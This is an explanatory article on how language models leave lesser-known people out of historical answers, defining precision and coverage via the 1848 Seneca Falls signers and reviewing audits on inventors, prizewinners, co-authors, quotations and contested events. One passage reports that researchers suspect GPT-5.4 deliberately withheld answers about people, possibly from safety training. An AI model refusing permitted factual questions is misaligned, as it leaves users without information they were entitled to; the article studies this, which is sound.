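# How language models leave less famous people out of history

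## What counts as leaving someone out

Many people now ask language models, which are programs that generate text, the questions they once looked up in an encyclopedia. When someone asks who took part in an event or made a discovery, the answer tends to name a few famous people without mentioning that there were others. Here, a historical actor is anyone who took part in a documented event, movement, discovery or work. Much of the research on such gaps concerns living scholars, word lists or general facts, so the basic terms are easiest to explain with a historical case in which the full list of names survives.

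On 20 July 1848, at a women's rights convention in Seneca Falls, New York, 100 people signed the Declaration of Sentiments, a statement of women's grievances modeled on the Declaration of Independence. The National Park Service's *Signers of the Declaration of Sentiments* lists them all, 68 women and 32 men. Dorf's post for the US National Archives, *A Declaration for the Rights of Women*, gives the same figures.

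In an invented example, a model is asked who signed the Declaration of Sentiments at Seneca Falls in 1848, and it names Elizabeth Cady Stanton, Lucretia Mott, Frederick Douglass, Martha C. Wright, Mary Ann M'Clintock, Jane C. Hunt, Amy Post and Susan B. Anthony. All of them signed except Anthony. According to the National Park Service's *Susan B. Anthony*, she was teaching in Canajoharie, New York, that year and first met Stanton in 1851. Accounts often mistakenly place her at the convention, as Waxman (2020) notes in *How History Classes on the Women’s Suffrage Movement Leave Out the Work*.

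### Precision and coverage

Precision is the share of what an answer states that is correct, which is 7/8, or 87.5%, for the invented answer. Coverage is the share of the reference set that the answer includes. The reference set is the list of people or facts used as the standard of completeness, here the 100 signers, so coverage is 7/100. If A is the set of names in the answer and R is the reference set, and R is complete, precision is |A ∩ R| / |A| and coverage is |A ∩ R| / |R|.

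Precision and coverage have the same numerator, but they can differ widely. Removing Anthony from the answer raises precision to 100% but leaves coverage at 7%, because 93 of the people who signed are still missing. One of them is Charlotte Woodward, who, as Dorf notes, was the only woman present at Seneca Falls who lived to see the 1920 constitutional amendment that gave American women the vote.

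Real models show the same kind of gap. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models in September and October 2026 for all the facts they knew about subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia. They checked the output against each subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its coverage was 8.9%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest coverage, 34.9%, with 64.0% precision. The test covered facts about single subjects, not lists of historical actors. The reference sets also averaged 110 facts per subject, mostly from search snippets, so some of what the models left out was surely trivia. But when the researchers compared three of the models on ten kinds of subject, people fared worst. On people, GPT-5.4 had 81.6% precision and 13.5% coverage.

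### What the question asked for

An answer omits someone if it leaves out a person whom a fair reading of the question would include. Rhoda Palmer signed the declaration, so leaving her off a list of signers is an omission. It is not an omission to leave her out of an answer about who planned the convention, because five other women planned it at a tea, according to the White House's *The Lost History*.

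No complete list of attendees exists to check a model's answer against, and nobody knows exactly how many names are missing. The National Park Service brochure *The First Wave Statue Exhibit* puts attendance at more than 300, while Waxman puts it at around 200 to 300. Of the 20 statues in the park's visitor centre, 11 represent "anonymous" participants who attended but did not sign.

Philosophers of language disagree about what counts as an answer to a "who" question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* uses the example "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" For Groenendijk and Stokhof, the question has one true and exhaustive answer. If Paul and Nina are coming and nobody else is, that answer is "Only Paul and Nina are coming." On the earlier accounts of Hamblin and Karttunen, "Paul is coming" counts as an answer. A third approach, inquisitive semantics, accepts any reply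 that resolves the issue the question raises. The eight-name reply falls far short of Groenendijk and Stokhof's standard, but each of its seven correct names is an answer on Hamblin and Karttunen's accounts. These theories don't settle what a pupil wants to know about Seneca Falls, and defenders of selection will point out that a pupil may be better off with seven names than with a hundred.

Even in this reference set, the spelling of some names varies by source. The original document is missing, and the White House search for it found nothing closer than the text Douglass's print shop produced in 1848. *Searching for the Seneca Falls 100*, a research blog that tries to trace every signer, reprints the names from that text. It lists Robert Smallbridge and David Spalding, while the National Park Service lists Robert Smalldridge and David Salding. If a model used one spelling and the reference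 set used the other, a scoring program that compared names letter by letter could count a correct name as both an error and an omission.

### Silence, error and refusal

An omission is silent if the answer gives the reader no sign of it. If the invented answer had ended with "and 93 others", its precision and coverage, counted in names, would not have changed, but the reader would have known that most of the list was missing. "The signers included" is a weaker signal, because the reader can tell that there were more signers but not whether there were two more or two hundred.

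A bare list gives no such signal, and readers have some reason to take it as complete. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation rely on one another to follow certain maxims. One, as worded in the course sheet *Grice's System*, is "Make your contribution as informative as is required." A reader who asks for the signers, gets eight names and assumes the answer follows this maxim will conclude that only eight people signed, though no sentence in the answer states this.

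Silent omissions are also hard to catch. A checker can challenge Anthony's name just by looking her up, but to notice that Charlotte Woodward is missing, the checker must already have the list or be able to rebuild it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested this difference by planting errors in answer keys and asking models to review them. The models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Those experiments used word lists and computer code, and the reviewers were models, so the ratio may not carry over to a historian reading a list of names. The reason for it does carry over, because the historian can see a wrong name and question it but has nothing on the page that points to a missing one.

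An omission differs from a false statement, though one answer can contain both. The invented answer has one false inclusion and 93 omissions. If it had begun "Eight people signed the declaration", it would also have falsely claimed to be complete. Researchers in other fields have found that they need separate labels. *Beyond Omission* (2026), which scores answers in Bengali and English on whether they supply critical information, labels each required item that earns no credit as omitted, incorrect, insufficient or non-answer. In one of its tasks, a user's files have strange extensions and will not open. A Bengali answer from the model Qwen failed to advise disconnecting the computer from the network, which is an omission. It also gave advice that could destroy the evidence, which a count of omissions alone would not include. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in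 Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) also separates the two labels, and gives both to an answer that is incomplete and incorrect.

A model that refuses to answer or says "I don't know" openly leaves everyone out. Coverage is zero in both cases, and precision is undefined because the answer states nothing. A model that refuses may have the facts, whereas one that honestly says "I don't know" lacks them, but the two can look identical from outside. Giordano and Razniewski told their models to return an empty list for any subject they did not know. GPT-5.4 returned one for 32 of 100 people, and for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. They suspect that the model deliberately abstained, perhaps as a by-product of safety training, rather than that it lacked the knowledge. This can't be inferred from the count alone, because a person drawn at random from Wikipedia may be more obscure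 than an event drawn the same way. Models also don't reliably return an empty list for subjects that do not exist. Given 100 of these, such as the "Valdora Strait", GPT-5.4 made claims about 22 and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

### How a model comes to produce a name

A model gets most of its knowledge of history from pretraining, in which a training program goes through an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's parameters so that the model gives more probability to whatever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. The parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's output. Anything the model learned about Charlotte Woodward is stored in the same parameters as its grammar, and there is no separate list of events and participants that anyone could read.

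Researchers therefore have to infer from a model's output what it has stored. A fact is encoded if it is present in the model's parameters. The evidence for encoding is that the model completes the fact when given text like its source. For example, given the opening words of a passage about the signers, it supplies the right surname. A model recalls a fact if it produces the stored fact when asked. It can encode a fact and still fail to recall it, much as a person can fail to come up with a name but recognise it in print. Many papers, including Chen and colleagues', use "recall" to mean coverage, or how much of a list an answer includes, which readers may confuse with a model's ability to produce a stored fact.

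After pretraining, developers usually train the model further on human preferences. People compare or rate answers, and the training makes the kinds of answer they favour more likely. This stage affects tone, length and what the model declines to discuss, so it could change which names appear in the model's answers even if it added or removed no facts, though how much it does so needs to be measured.

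The model then writes its answer one token at a time, with each choice depending on the question and everything written so far. Chen and colleagues express the probability of a list as the product of each item's probability given the items before it, times the probability of stopping after the last one. A list of signers therefore depends on which name the model chooses next and whether it stops there. Many current models first generate thinking, which is text that works towards an answer, and can use it to gather candidate names. The basic procedure does not check the finished list against the full set of people who belong on it.

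### Exposure, popularity and the long tail

A person's exposure is how often the training text mentions them. Popularity is how widely a person is known, and researchers usually estimate it from views of the person's Wikipedia page. Both are very uneven. A few names appear constantly, while a great many people and facts are each mentioned only rarely. This second group is called the long tail, and it includes most of the 100 signers.

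A person's exposure in the training data directly affects what a model could have learned about them, but few outsiders can measure it. Most developers do not publish their training data, and even when they do, there is so much of it that counting is expensive. Researchers can use page views instead, which are public and free, because text tends to mention the people whom readers look up. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual errors in models, uses page views for this reason, together with other measures such as the length of the subject's page.

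In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) could check how well page views stand in for mentions in training data because the OLMo models' training data, 7.4 trillion tokens, are open. They sampled people and four other kinds of subject, counted every mention of each name and its unambiguous variants, and kept the 200 least-mentioned and 200 most-mentioned of each kind. They then compared the counts with page views from July 2015 to December 2024. For people, the rank correlation between the two was 0.820, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. The sampling inflates that figure because it leaves out the middle of the range, so page views need to do little more than separate the famous from the obscure. The correlation was 0.557 among the 200 most-mentioned people and 0.003 among the 200 least-mentioned.

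A looser check supports this. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared page views with how often names occur in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles and found a rank correlation of 0.351. Page views can therefore show that Frederick Douglass is better known than Experience Gibbs, another signer, but they are nearly useless for ranking Gibbs against Rhoda Palmer, and a signer with no Wikipedia page has no views to count. Counting mentions is also unreliable for little-known people. The signers include a John Jones, a Sarah Smith and a Mary Martin, and most text containing those names is about other people.

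### What is in dispute

Researchers do not agree on why the less famous go missing. A model that leaves out Rhoda Palmer may never have encoded that she signed, because too little of its training text mentions her. It may have encoded the fact but fail to recall it when the question names the event rather than her. Or it may be able to produce her name, but produce better-known names first and stop before reaching hers. The reader sees the same eight names in all three cases, so separating the explanations requires tests that go beyond the answer itself. The sources also have omissions that predate language models. The *History of Woman Suffrage*, through which Stanton and Anthony established Seneca Falls as part of the movement's history, runs to more than 5,700 pages, yet Waxman reports that it leaves out many Black activists.

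Whether an omission is a fault is a separate dispute, since every short account has to leave people out and some choose well whom to include. But a reader of the eight names cannot tell whether they are a good selection or a nearly complete list. A completeness flag would help readers tell the difference by stating in the answer how much it probably leaves out, or where. To write an accurate flag, a model would have to estimate how many people it had not named, and whether training can teach it to do this is an open question.

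## Who goes missing from models' historical answers

The answer listing eight names from Seneca Falls is invented. To learn who goes missing from real answers, researchers run audits in which they put a fixed set of questions to several models, usually many times, and count the names in the answers. The audits so far cover different people, including rival inventors, prizewinners, authors of quotations and living scholars, and the wording of the questions affects the results a good deal.

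### Rival inventors

Many inventions have more than one claimant. Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi with radio, while Russians credit Alexander Popov and honor him with an annual Radio Day. In June 2026, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 such disputes for *Same question, different history*. For each dispute they wrote an open question ("Who invented X?") and others that named two claimants ("Did A or B invent X?"). They wrote the questions in 12 languages and asked each one five times, which gave them 75,896 answers to analyze. They used another language model to list the claimants named in each answer and record whether the answer presented the credit as disputed. A second model from a different company did the same for the answers from nine of the 11 models. The two agreed on 98.4% of decisions about who an answer named, but no human coders checked a sample.

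Only 4.6% of the answers gave a single account without mentioning a rival or any disagreement, which Guey and colleagues call erasure. The figure is low partly because only 252 of the 1,380 prompts (18%) were open questions, while the rest supplied two names. The rate was 11.2% for open questions and 3.1% for the others. The open-question rate is the better guide to ordinary use because a pupil who has never heard of Popov can't name him in the question.

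The rate of single-name answers also varied by dispute, from 23.6% for insulin, 16.2% for the liquid-fuel rocket and 10.0% for the airplane to zero in 1,980 answers about calculus. Such answers were common where a dominant English-language figure had less famous rivals. Nearly every answer about insulin named the Canadian Frederick Banting, but about 31% left out the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu. Practically every answer about calculus named both claimants, Newton and Leibniz.

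Grok 4.3 had the highest rate, 11.5%, and GLM-5.1 the lowest, 0.7%. Short answers have less room to mention rivals, but length explains only part of the difference. Qwen3.6-plus averaged 1,295 tokens per answer and still had a rate of 10.3%, while GPT-5.3 Chat averaged 207 tokens and had a rate of 3.2%.

An answer can acknowledge a dispute and still leave out some of the people in it. Only 0.8% of answers about the invention of radio gave a single undisputed account. Marconi appeared in at least 98% of answers whatever the language, but Popov appeared in only 48% of answers in languages other than Russian, the Brazilian Roberto Landell de Moura in 51% in languages other than Portuguese, and the Indian physicist Jagadish Chandra Bose in 29% in languages other than Hindi. Most of these answers tell the reader that Marconi's claim has rivals, but the reader may not learn who they are.

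Even these percentages probably overstate how often models mention the lesser-known claimants unprompted, because they combine open questions with questions that supplied names. When a question included a claimant's name, 84% to 91% of answers repeated it. Answers to open questions alone would presumably mention Popov and Bose less often.

### The language of the question

Guey and colleagues assigned each claimant the main language of the country most associated with the claim. They therefore assigned Tesla English, despite his Serbian origin. They then compared how often answers in that language named the claimant with how often answers in the other 11 did.

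| Claimant | Invention or discovery | Associated language | Answers naming the claimant in that language | Answers naming the claimant in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Choe Yun-ui | Movable-type printing | Korean | 71% | 59% |
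| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Nicolae Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% |
| Alexander Graham Bell | Telephone | English | 100% | 100% |
| Isaac Newton | Calculus | English | 100% | 100% |

Across all 49 claimants, asking in the associated language multiplied the odds of naming the claimant by 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43). The odds are the chance that an answer names someone divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half the answers in other languages name a claimant, an odds ratio of 1.80 means that about 64% do in the associated language. The average gain was only 6.3 percentage points because people like Bell and Newton already appeared in almost every answer. For open questions alone, the odds ratio was 3.01.

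This estimate adjusts for answer length because longer answers name more people. Answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter, at 666 tokens against 714, so length could not have produced the effect. The estimate could still be inflated if the model reading the answers spots Popov's name more easily in Cyrillic than in a transliteration. When the researchers kept only claimants whose associated language uses the Latin alphabet, the odds ratio fell to 1.49 but remained clearly above 1.

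Guey and colleagues also tested whether national commemoration explains the pattern. They looked for eight kinds of official recognition for each claimant, including a holiday, a banknote, a postage stamp and a place in school textbooks. Popov has all eight. The language effect grew by a factor of 1.11 for each kind of recognition. It was weaker for claimants who already dominate the written record of their dispute, with a factor of 0.76.

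Commemoration alone doesn't explain several cases. Choe Yun-ui and Jost Bürgi, a Swiss claimant to logarithms, have none of the eight kinds of commemoration, yet Choe gained 11 points in Korean and Bürgi gained 9 in German. Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a claimant to the discovery of oxygen, has five kinds and gained nothing in Swedish. The size of a claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question also explained little of the effect. Guey and colleagues suspect that the wider body of text in each language is responsible, but they could not measure it.

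The audit included magnetic resonance imaging as a control. Its three claimants all count as English, so the question's language should make no difference to how often each is named. But English answers named each of them 2 to 4 points more often. That difference is far smaller than Popov's 37-point gain, but it is a reason not to read much into Meucci's 6-point gain.

The models replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the audit can't separate the effect of asking in Russian from the effect of answering in Russian. An experiment that varied the question's language but fixed the answer's would separate them. The choice of cases and languages is also narrow. Most of the disputes concern Western science and technology of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, nine of the 12 languages are European, and Bi Sheng is the only Chinese claimant.

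### The most prominent people in a field

Language made less difference to the top names in an earlier audit, *One world, one opinion?* (Goethals and Rhue, 2024). Goethals and Rhue asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B questions of the form "Who is the greatest physicist?" They used 15 professions, including loose ones such as "leader" and "person", and five descriptions: greatest, most influential, most important, most famous and most impactful. They asked each model every combination five times in each of ten languages, which gave 11,250 answers. GPT-4o translated the questions out of English and the answers back into it, and a name-recognition program extracted the people's names.

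The models gave 750 answers for each profession. In every profession, at least one person appeared in more than two-thirds of the answers, while many others appeared only once or a few times. Alan Turing appeared in 96.4% of the answers about computer scientists, Adam Smith in 96.3% of those about economists and Leonardo da Vinci in 93.2% of those about artists. Even for "leader", where opinion might differ most, Gandhi appeared in 70.0%.

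Goethals and Rhue summarized this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it is 0 when everyone named is mentioned equally often, and it approaches 1 as one person receives nearly all the mentions. The coefficient was above 0.70 for every profession.

The answers varied somewhat between languages. Isaac Newton was the most frequently named mathematician in all ten. Gandhi was the most frequently named political figure in most languages, but Mao Zedong led in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali. Languages with more similar vocabularies tended to produce more similar lists. Guey and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since asking in Russian brought Popov into more answers without displacing Marconi.

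This audit is hard to use as evidence of omission because its questions ask for fame or something close to it. "Alan Turing" is a complete answer to "Who is the most famous computer scientist?" The models also named other people, 5.8 per answer on average, but the same few names recurred. John von Neumann appeared in 48.5% of the answers about computer scientists, Grace Hopper in 34.3% and Ada Lovelace in 30.7%. Without a reference set, though, nobody can say who else should have appeared. Goethals and Rhue also had no human answers for comparison, and people asked the same questions might well name Turing and Smith just as often.

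The name counts also contain errors. The published list for computer scientists has "Tim Berners" and "Lee" as two people, each in about 42% of answers, evidently because the program split Tim Berners-Lee's name. Mistakes like this would not change Turing's position at the top, but they make the count of about 2,400 different people unreliable.

### Co-authors of living scholars

A bibliography lists each paper's authors, so researchers can use it to check a model's list of someone's co-authors. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, did this for 1,596 scholars from ten fields and eight world regions. Half came from the most-cited quarter of their group and half from the least-cited quarter, and all had more than 100 citations. Although these scholars are living, the task resembles asking who worked with a given scientist in the past.

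Researchers asked three models, without web search, to name each scholar's "top coauthors", up to the number listed on the scholar's Google Scholar profile. DeepSeek R1's coverage of the listed coauthors was 21% for highly cited scholars and 9% for less-cited ones. Mixtral 8x7B's was 15% and 8%, and Llama 4 Scout's was 12% and 6%.

The audit's headline figures for DeepSeek R1, 70% and 35%, are much higher because they use another database, OpenAlex. OpenAlex lists an average of about 172 co-authors per scholar, compared with about 15 in Google Scholar. In the OpenAlex comparison, Kalhor and Mashhadi divided the number of matches by the smaller of the two databases' totals. A model could therefore score 100% by matching 15 of 172 people, so the 70% does not measure coverage.

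The scoring was also lenient. It compared only surnames and accepted near-misses, so "Chen" would count as a match for "Cheng". Under the strictest matching tested, DeepSeek R1's OpenAlex scores fell to 33% and 10%, and its Google Scholar scores to 11% and 3%. But the highly cited scholars' advantage grew from about twofold to more than threefold, so lucky near-matches do not explain it.

Kalhor and Mashhadi dropped answers in which a model declined to list anyone and lists with no support in the databases. If such failures were more common for less-cited scholars, the published gap is too small. But some of the missing co-authors may have started working with a scholar after the model's training ended, so its training text could not have included those collaborations.

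The advantage was not universal. For clinical medicine, DeepSeek R1 showed no significant difference between the two groups when compared with Google Scholar, and for scholars in sub-Saharan Africa the difference was only marginal. Kalhor and Mashhadi read these results as signs of more balanced training data. A non-significant result can also mean that the subgroup was too small to detect a difference.

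### Gender and race

Prizes provide complete lists of historical figures. Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 who won each Nobel Prize from 1901 on and each Oscar for best actor or actress from 1929 on. They calculated a miss rate, the share of attempts in which a model failed to give the winner's surname, whether it gave a wrong name or declined to answer.

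At its most predictable setting, GPT-3.5 missed 37.5% of women and 29.2% of men at the Oscars. Among Nobel laureates, it missed men more often, at 35.2% against 24.1% of women. GPT-4 made far fewer errors. It missed 3.1% of women and 2.3% of men at the Oscars, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 2.0% of women and 4.3% of men among the laureates.

The directions match how prominent the winners are online. Women laureates had on average 260% more Google search results than men, while winning actresses had 17% fewer than winning actors. Rhue and colleagues suggest that the recent celebration of women's achievements explains the women laureates' advantage. However, they did not adjust the miss rates for search results, and women are only about 5% of the laureates, so a few very famous women can raise their average. GPT-4's wrong answers about the physics prize contained a higher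 share of women than the real list of winners does, solely because they included Marie Curie.

If fame alone explained who goes missing, equally famous people should appear equally often, whatever their race or gender. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this with quotations in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*. They estimated each author's fame from Google search results and matched Black women, Black men, White women and White men one to one. The resulting set had 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, and average fame was almost identical across the four groups. They matched Asian, Black, Latino and White authors in the same way for a second set. Both sets contain people who were quoted, not participants in events.

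The 11 models were poor at identifying the author of a quotation. When asked directly, GPT-5.1 was right 26.7% of the time on the first set, and several models were right less than 10% of the time. Every model was most accurate on quotations from White men. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 10 percentage points more accurate on these than on quotations from any other group, and they were least accurate on quotations from Black women.

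Berman and colleagues also asked the models to summarize the context in which a quotation was written, without asking who wrote it. GPT-5.1 named no author for 47.1% of White men's quotations, 59.8% of Black men's, 60.3% of White women's and 63.9% of Black women's. Berman and colleagues are concerned that these rates differ by group, but they don't claim that naming the author is always right, and an answer about context can be good without a name.

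A model can't name an author it has no information about, so a second test repeated the request with a prompt that listed five quotations and their authors, including the quotation in question. The gaps mostly shrank. GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author for 3.6% of White men's quotations and 3.9% of Black women's. Llama 4 Maverick still failed for 15.1% of White men's and 25.6% of Black women's, and three of the 11 models had a significantly lower failure rate for White men than for every other group. Adding the authors also draws attention to authorship, which could be one reason all the rates fell so much.

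The main objection to this audit is that search results are a crude measure of fame, since authors with equal numbers of results could still appear unequally often in training text. To check this, Berman and colleagues counted the authors' names in Dolma, an open collection of training text. In the first set, these counts had a correlation of 0.85 with the search results, with similar values for all four groups. They also searched for 3,188 of the quotations together with their authors' names, and found that Black women's quotations appeared with their names about as often as White men's did.

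These checks make it hard to attribute the whole gap to fame, although web searches can't show what was in a particular model's training data. They also make gender and race worth testing separately in historical questions. Kalhor and Mashhadi report that an earlier audit of theirs, also about co-authors, found no gender bias but found that models listed too many people with White and Asian names. The audit did not match scholars for fame.

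### Contested events and survivors' testimony

Some omissions concern events rather than people. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote one account based on mainstream scholarship and one based on a documented distortion, such as a government's denial. They then had five small or medium-sized models write about each event in 11 formats, including a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. Three other models judged whether each text was closer to the scholarly account.

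Under neutral instructions, the share of texts that failed this test ranged from 10.6% for Grok 3 mini to 31.6% for Mistral 7B. The models rarely endorsed the distorted version outright. Most of them failed most often by softening or leaving out the worst facts. This accounted for 54.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's failures, which would be about 6% of everything it wrote. Grok 3 mini more often treated the two accounts as equally valid.

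Failure rates also varied by format. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and among the lowest for fact checks and history textbooks. A post limited to 280 characters has little room for the facts in the reference account, so the assignment may explain some of these failures. One model, asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident of 1957, described a dam collapse that never happened. The label left out the event in the data set, the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded.

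The audit has no list of people for any event, so it can't show whether a text names the victims, the perpetrators or the officials who covered it up. Ortu and colleagues chose the events and wrote the accounts without professional historians, and 84.2% of the events come from seven countries. In a check on 30 texts, the judging models agreed with the majority of five human raters 86.2% of the time. The models agreed less with one another on the type of failure, so the shares for softening and omission are less certain than the overall failure rates.

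A model can also leave out people's experiences when it summarizes a text that describes them. In a 2025 essay, Jan Burzlaff, a historian of Nazi Germany at Cornell University, examined ChatGPT's summaries of testimonies that Holocaust survivors recorded in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut in 1995. There were five testimonies, according to ScienceBlog. One came from Luisa D., who was seven during the events she described. When Luisa was dying of thirst, her mother cut her own finger to give her drops of blood. ChatGPT's summary left this out, according to Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*.

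Too little training data can't explain the omission in Luisa D.'s case, because the model was summarizing the testimony itself. Something in how it summarizes led it to leave out the detail. Burzlaff argues that ChatGPT ignored the emotional extent of the survivors' suffering, and that it will handle subtler histories no better. Five testimonies and one historian's reading can't establish how often this happens. A person summarizing to the same word limit might also have left out the episode, though many readers would think it the last thing to cut.

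### Questions outside these audits

None of these audits tests a model on who took part in an event with dozens or hundreds of participants and checks the answer against a full list. The Nobel questions come closest, but each science or literature prize has at most three winners, all of them famous. The audits leave out ordinary strikers, soldiers, sailors and petitioners, as well as most of the signers at Seneca Falls.

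The study by Guey and colleagues also largely leaves out assistants and collaborators, because it excluded disputes between claimants from the same country and calculated naming rates only for the principal rivals. Its insulin figures show how often answers omit Paulescu, but not how often they credit Banting without mentioning Charles Best, who worked with him in Toronto. For many discoveries, models may be more likely to omit colleagues like Best than foreign rivals.

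The evidence on women comes from prizewinners and people credited with quotations, who already have some public recognition. It doesn't show whether models' accounts of a revolution or a scientific expedition leave out the women who took part. There is even less evidence on colonized peoples. One case is Bose, who worked in Calcutta under British rule. Models named him less often than any other claimant to the invention of radio, even in Hindi. His first language, Bengali, was not among the 12 languages tested. Ortu and colleagues cover colonial history, but they score the account of events, not who appears in it.

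We can also learn little from the audits about models that can look things up. Kalhor and Mashhadi ruled out web searches, and Berman and colleagues turned off thinking in nearly every model that had it. A model that searches could copy a list of signers if someone had put one online. Most strikes and revolts have no surviving full list of participants, so an auditor would first have to reconstruct one from court records, payrolls or letters.

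## The view that training data say too little about obscure people

The simplest explanation for a missing name is that the model never learned it. Far more text connects Elizabeth Cady Stanton with Seneca Falls than connects Rhoda Palmer with it. If a fact must appear many times in the training data before a model encodes it, the model may encode that Stanton signed the declaration but not that Palmer did. Rewording the question would then not produce Palmer's name, except by a lucky guess.

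Researchers have been gathering evidence for this view since 2022. Most of it comes from trivia questions and living scientists, not historical actors.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that could have taught them each answer. To find those documents, they used entity linking, in which a program decides which person, place or thing each name in a text refers to, because a name like "Florence" can mean a city or a person. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

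For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Such documents often, but not always, state how the two are related. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

Accuracy rose steeply with the number of training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Counts of documents mentioning the subject alone or the answer alone predicted accuracy less well, and neither correlated with it when fewer than five documents mentioned both. This suggests that a historical figure's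 fame for one thing does little to help a model answer questions about another. A model may have trained on thousands of pages about Frederick Douglass, but the pages that matter for listing the signers at Seneca Falls are those that mention both him and Seneca Falls.

The models did worse on questions about rare facts even though those questions were not harder in themselves. People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text showed the opposite pattern, doing best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the right Wikipedia passage along with the question, the models' results resembled the human ones. This suggests that the models either lacked the information or could not produce it without help.

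To test cause and effect, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They then picked 100 questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of one of them. This removed about 30% of the collection. They trained a second model on the rest, and it did much worse on the questions that had lost many documents.

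The drop is good evidence that models get their answers from such documents, although some of it may be due to the second model training for 30% fewer steps. The main limitation is that both models did poorly on questions that had few documents to begin with, so deleting those documents made little difference. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a well-documented fact loses its documents, but not why the first model failed on facts that only ever had a handful, as is probably the case for most of the Seneca Falls signers.

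### Early tests by popularity

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used popularity in place of document counts. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, they built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions whose subjects range widely in Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models did better overall, but nearly all of the gain was on popular subjects. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's name can give away their nationality.

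*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divides people and other subjects into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. Among people in the film database IMDb, 0.48% are in the head and 98.31% are in the tail. Across about 18,000 questions, GPT-4 correctly answered 40.3% of those about the head, 33.4% of those about the torso and 19.0% of those about the tail.

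GPT-4 gave wrong answers to only 15.9% of the tail questions. For another 65%, it either gave no answer or replied "unsure", as the prompt told it to do when it lacked confidence. These responses suggest missing knowledge, though Sun and colleagues note that a model can also fail to produce a fact it has stored. Popularity isn't the only thing that matters, because GPT-4 got just 46.0% right even on the most popular tenth of the head questions.

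### Better counts and a controlled experiment

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) measured exposure more precisely than earlier work. It tracked about 400 million mentions of people, places and things in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and then trained 12 small models on that text. The number of passages that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer predicted the models' accuracy better than page views did.

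Exposure only partly explained which facts the largest model learned. As training went on, it learned about 8% of the facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times in its training data, and forgot about 5% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. Wording may be part of the reason. Among facts that appeared more than ten times, the model did somewhat better when the passages named both the subject and the answer instead of using pronouns or descriptions.

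*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-12B and other models with open training data were more accurate about subjects that the data mention more often. Accuracy also rose with how often the data use the particular name in the question. A woman who appears under her own name in some sources and her husband's in others could therefore be harder for a model to identify than her total number of mentions suggests.

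These results are correlations. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) controlled exposure directly by continuing a model's training on 4,000 sentences about 100 invented people, grouped in 50 pairs. The researchers varied how often each member of a pair appeared with certain keywords, then gave the model descriptions that both people partly matched but only one matched fully. The model's preference shifted towards whichever person had appeared more often with those keywords. This shows that exposure has a causal effect on which of two people the model prefers. That finding fits the idea that models favor famous names at least as well as the idea that they lack information about obscure ones.

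### Judgments of popularity

Mozafari and colleagues counted how often OLMo's training data mentioned 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products. They also asked two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, to rate each subject's popularity from 0 to 1,000. In a separate test, the models chose the more popular of two subjects. The researchers repeated each comparison three times, took the majority answer and ranked the subjects from the results, much as chess federations rank players from their games.

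Averaged over the five kinds of subject, the 32B model's ranking of who is well known had a correlation of 0.795 with exposure in its training text. Wikipedia page views had a slightly lower correlation, 0.755, and the 7B model's ranking had a correlation of 0.737.

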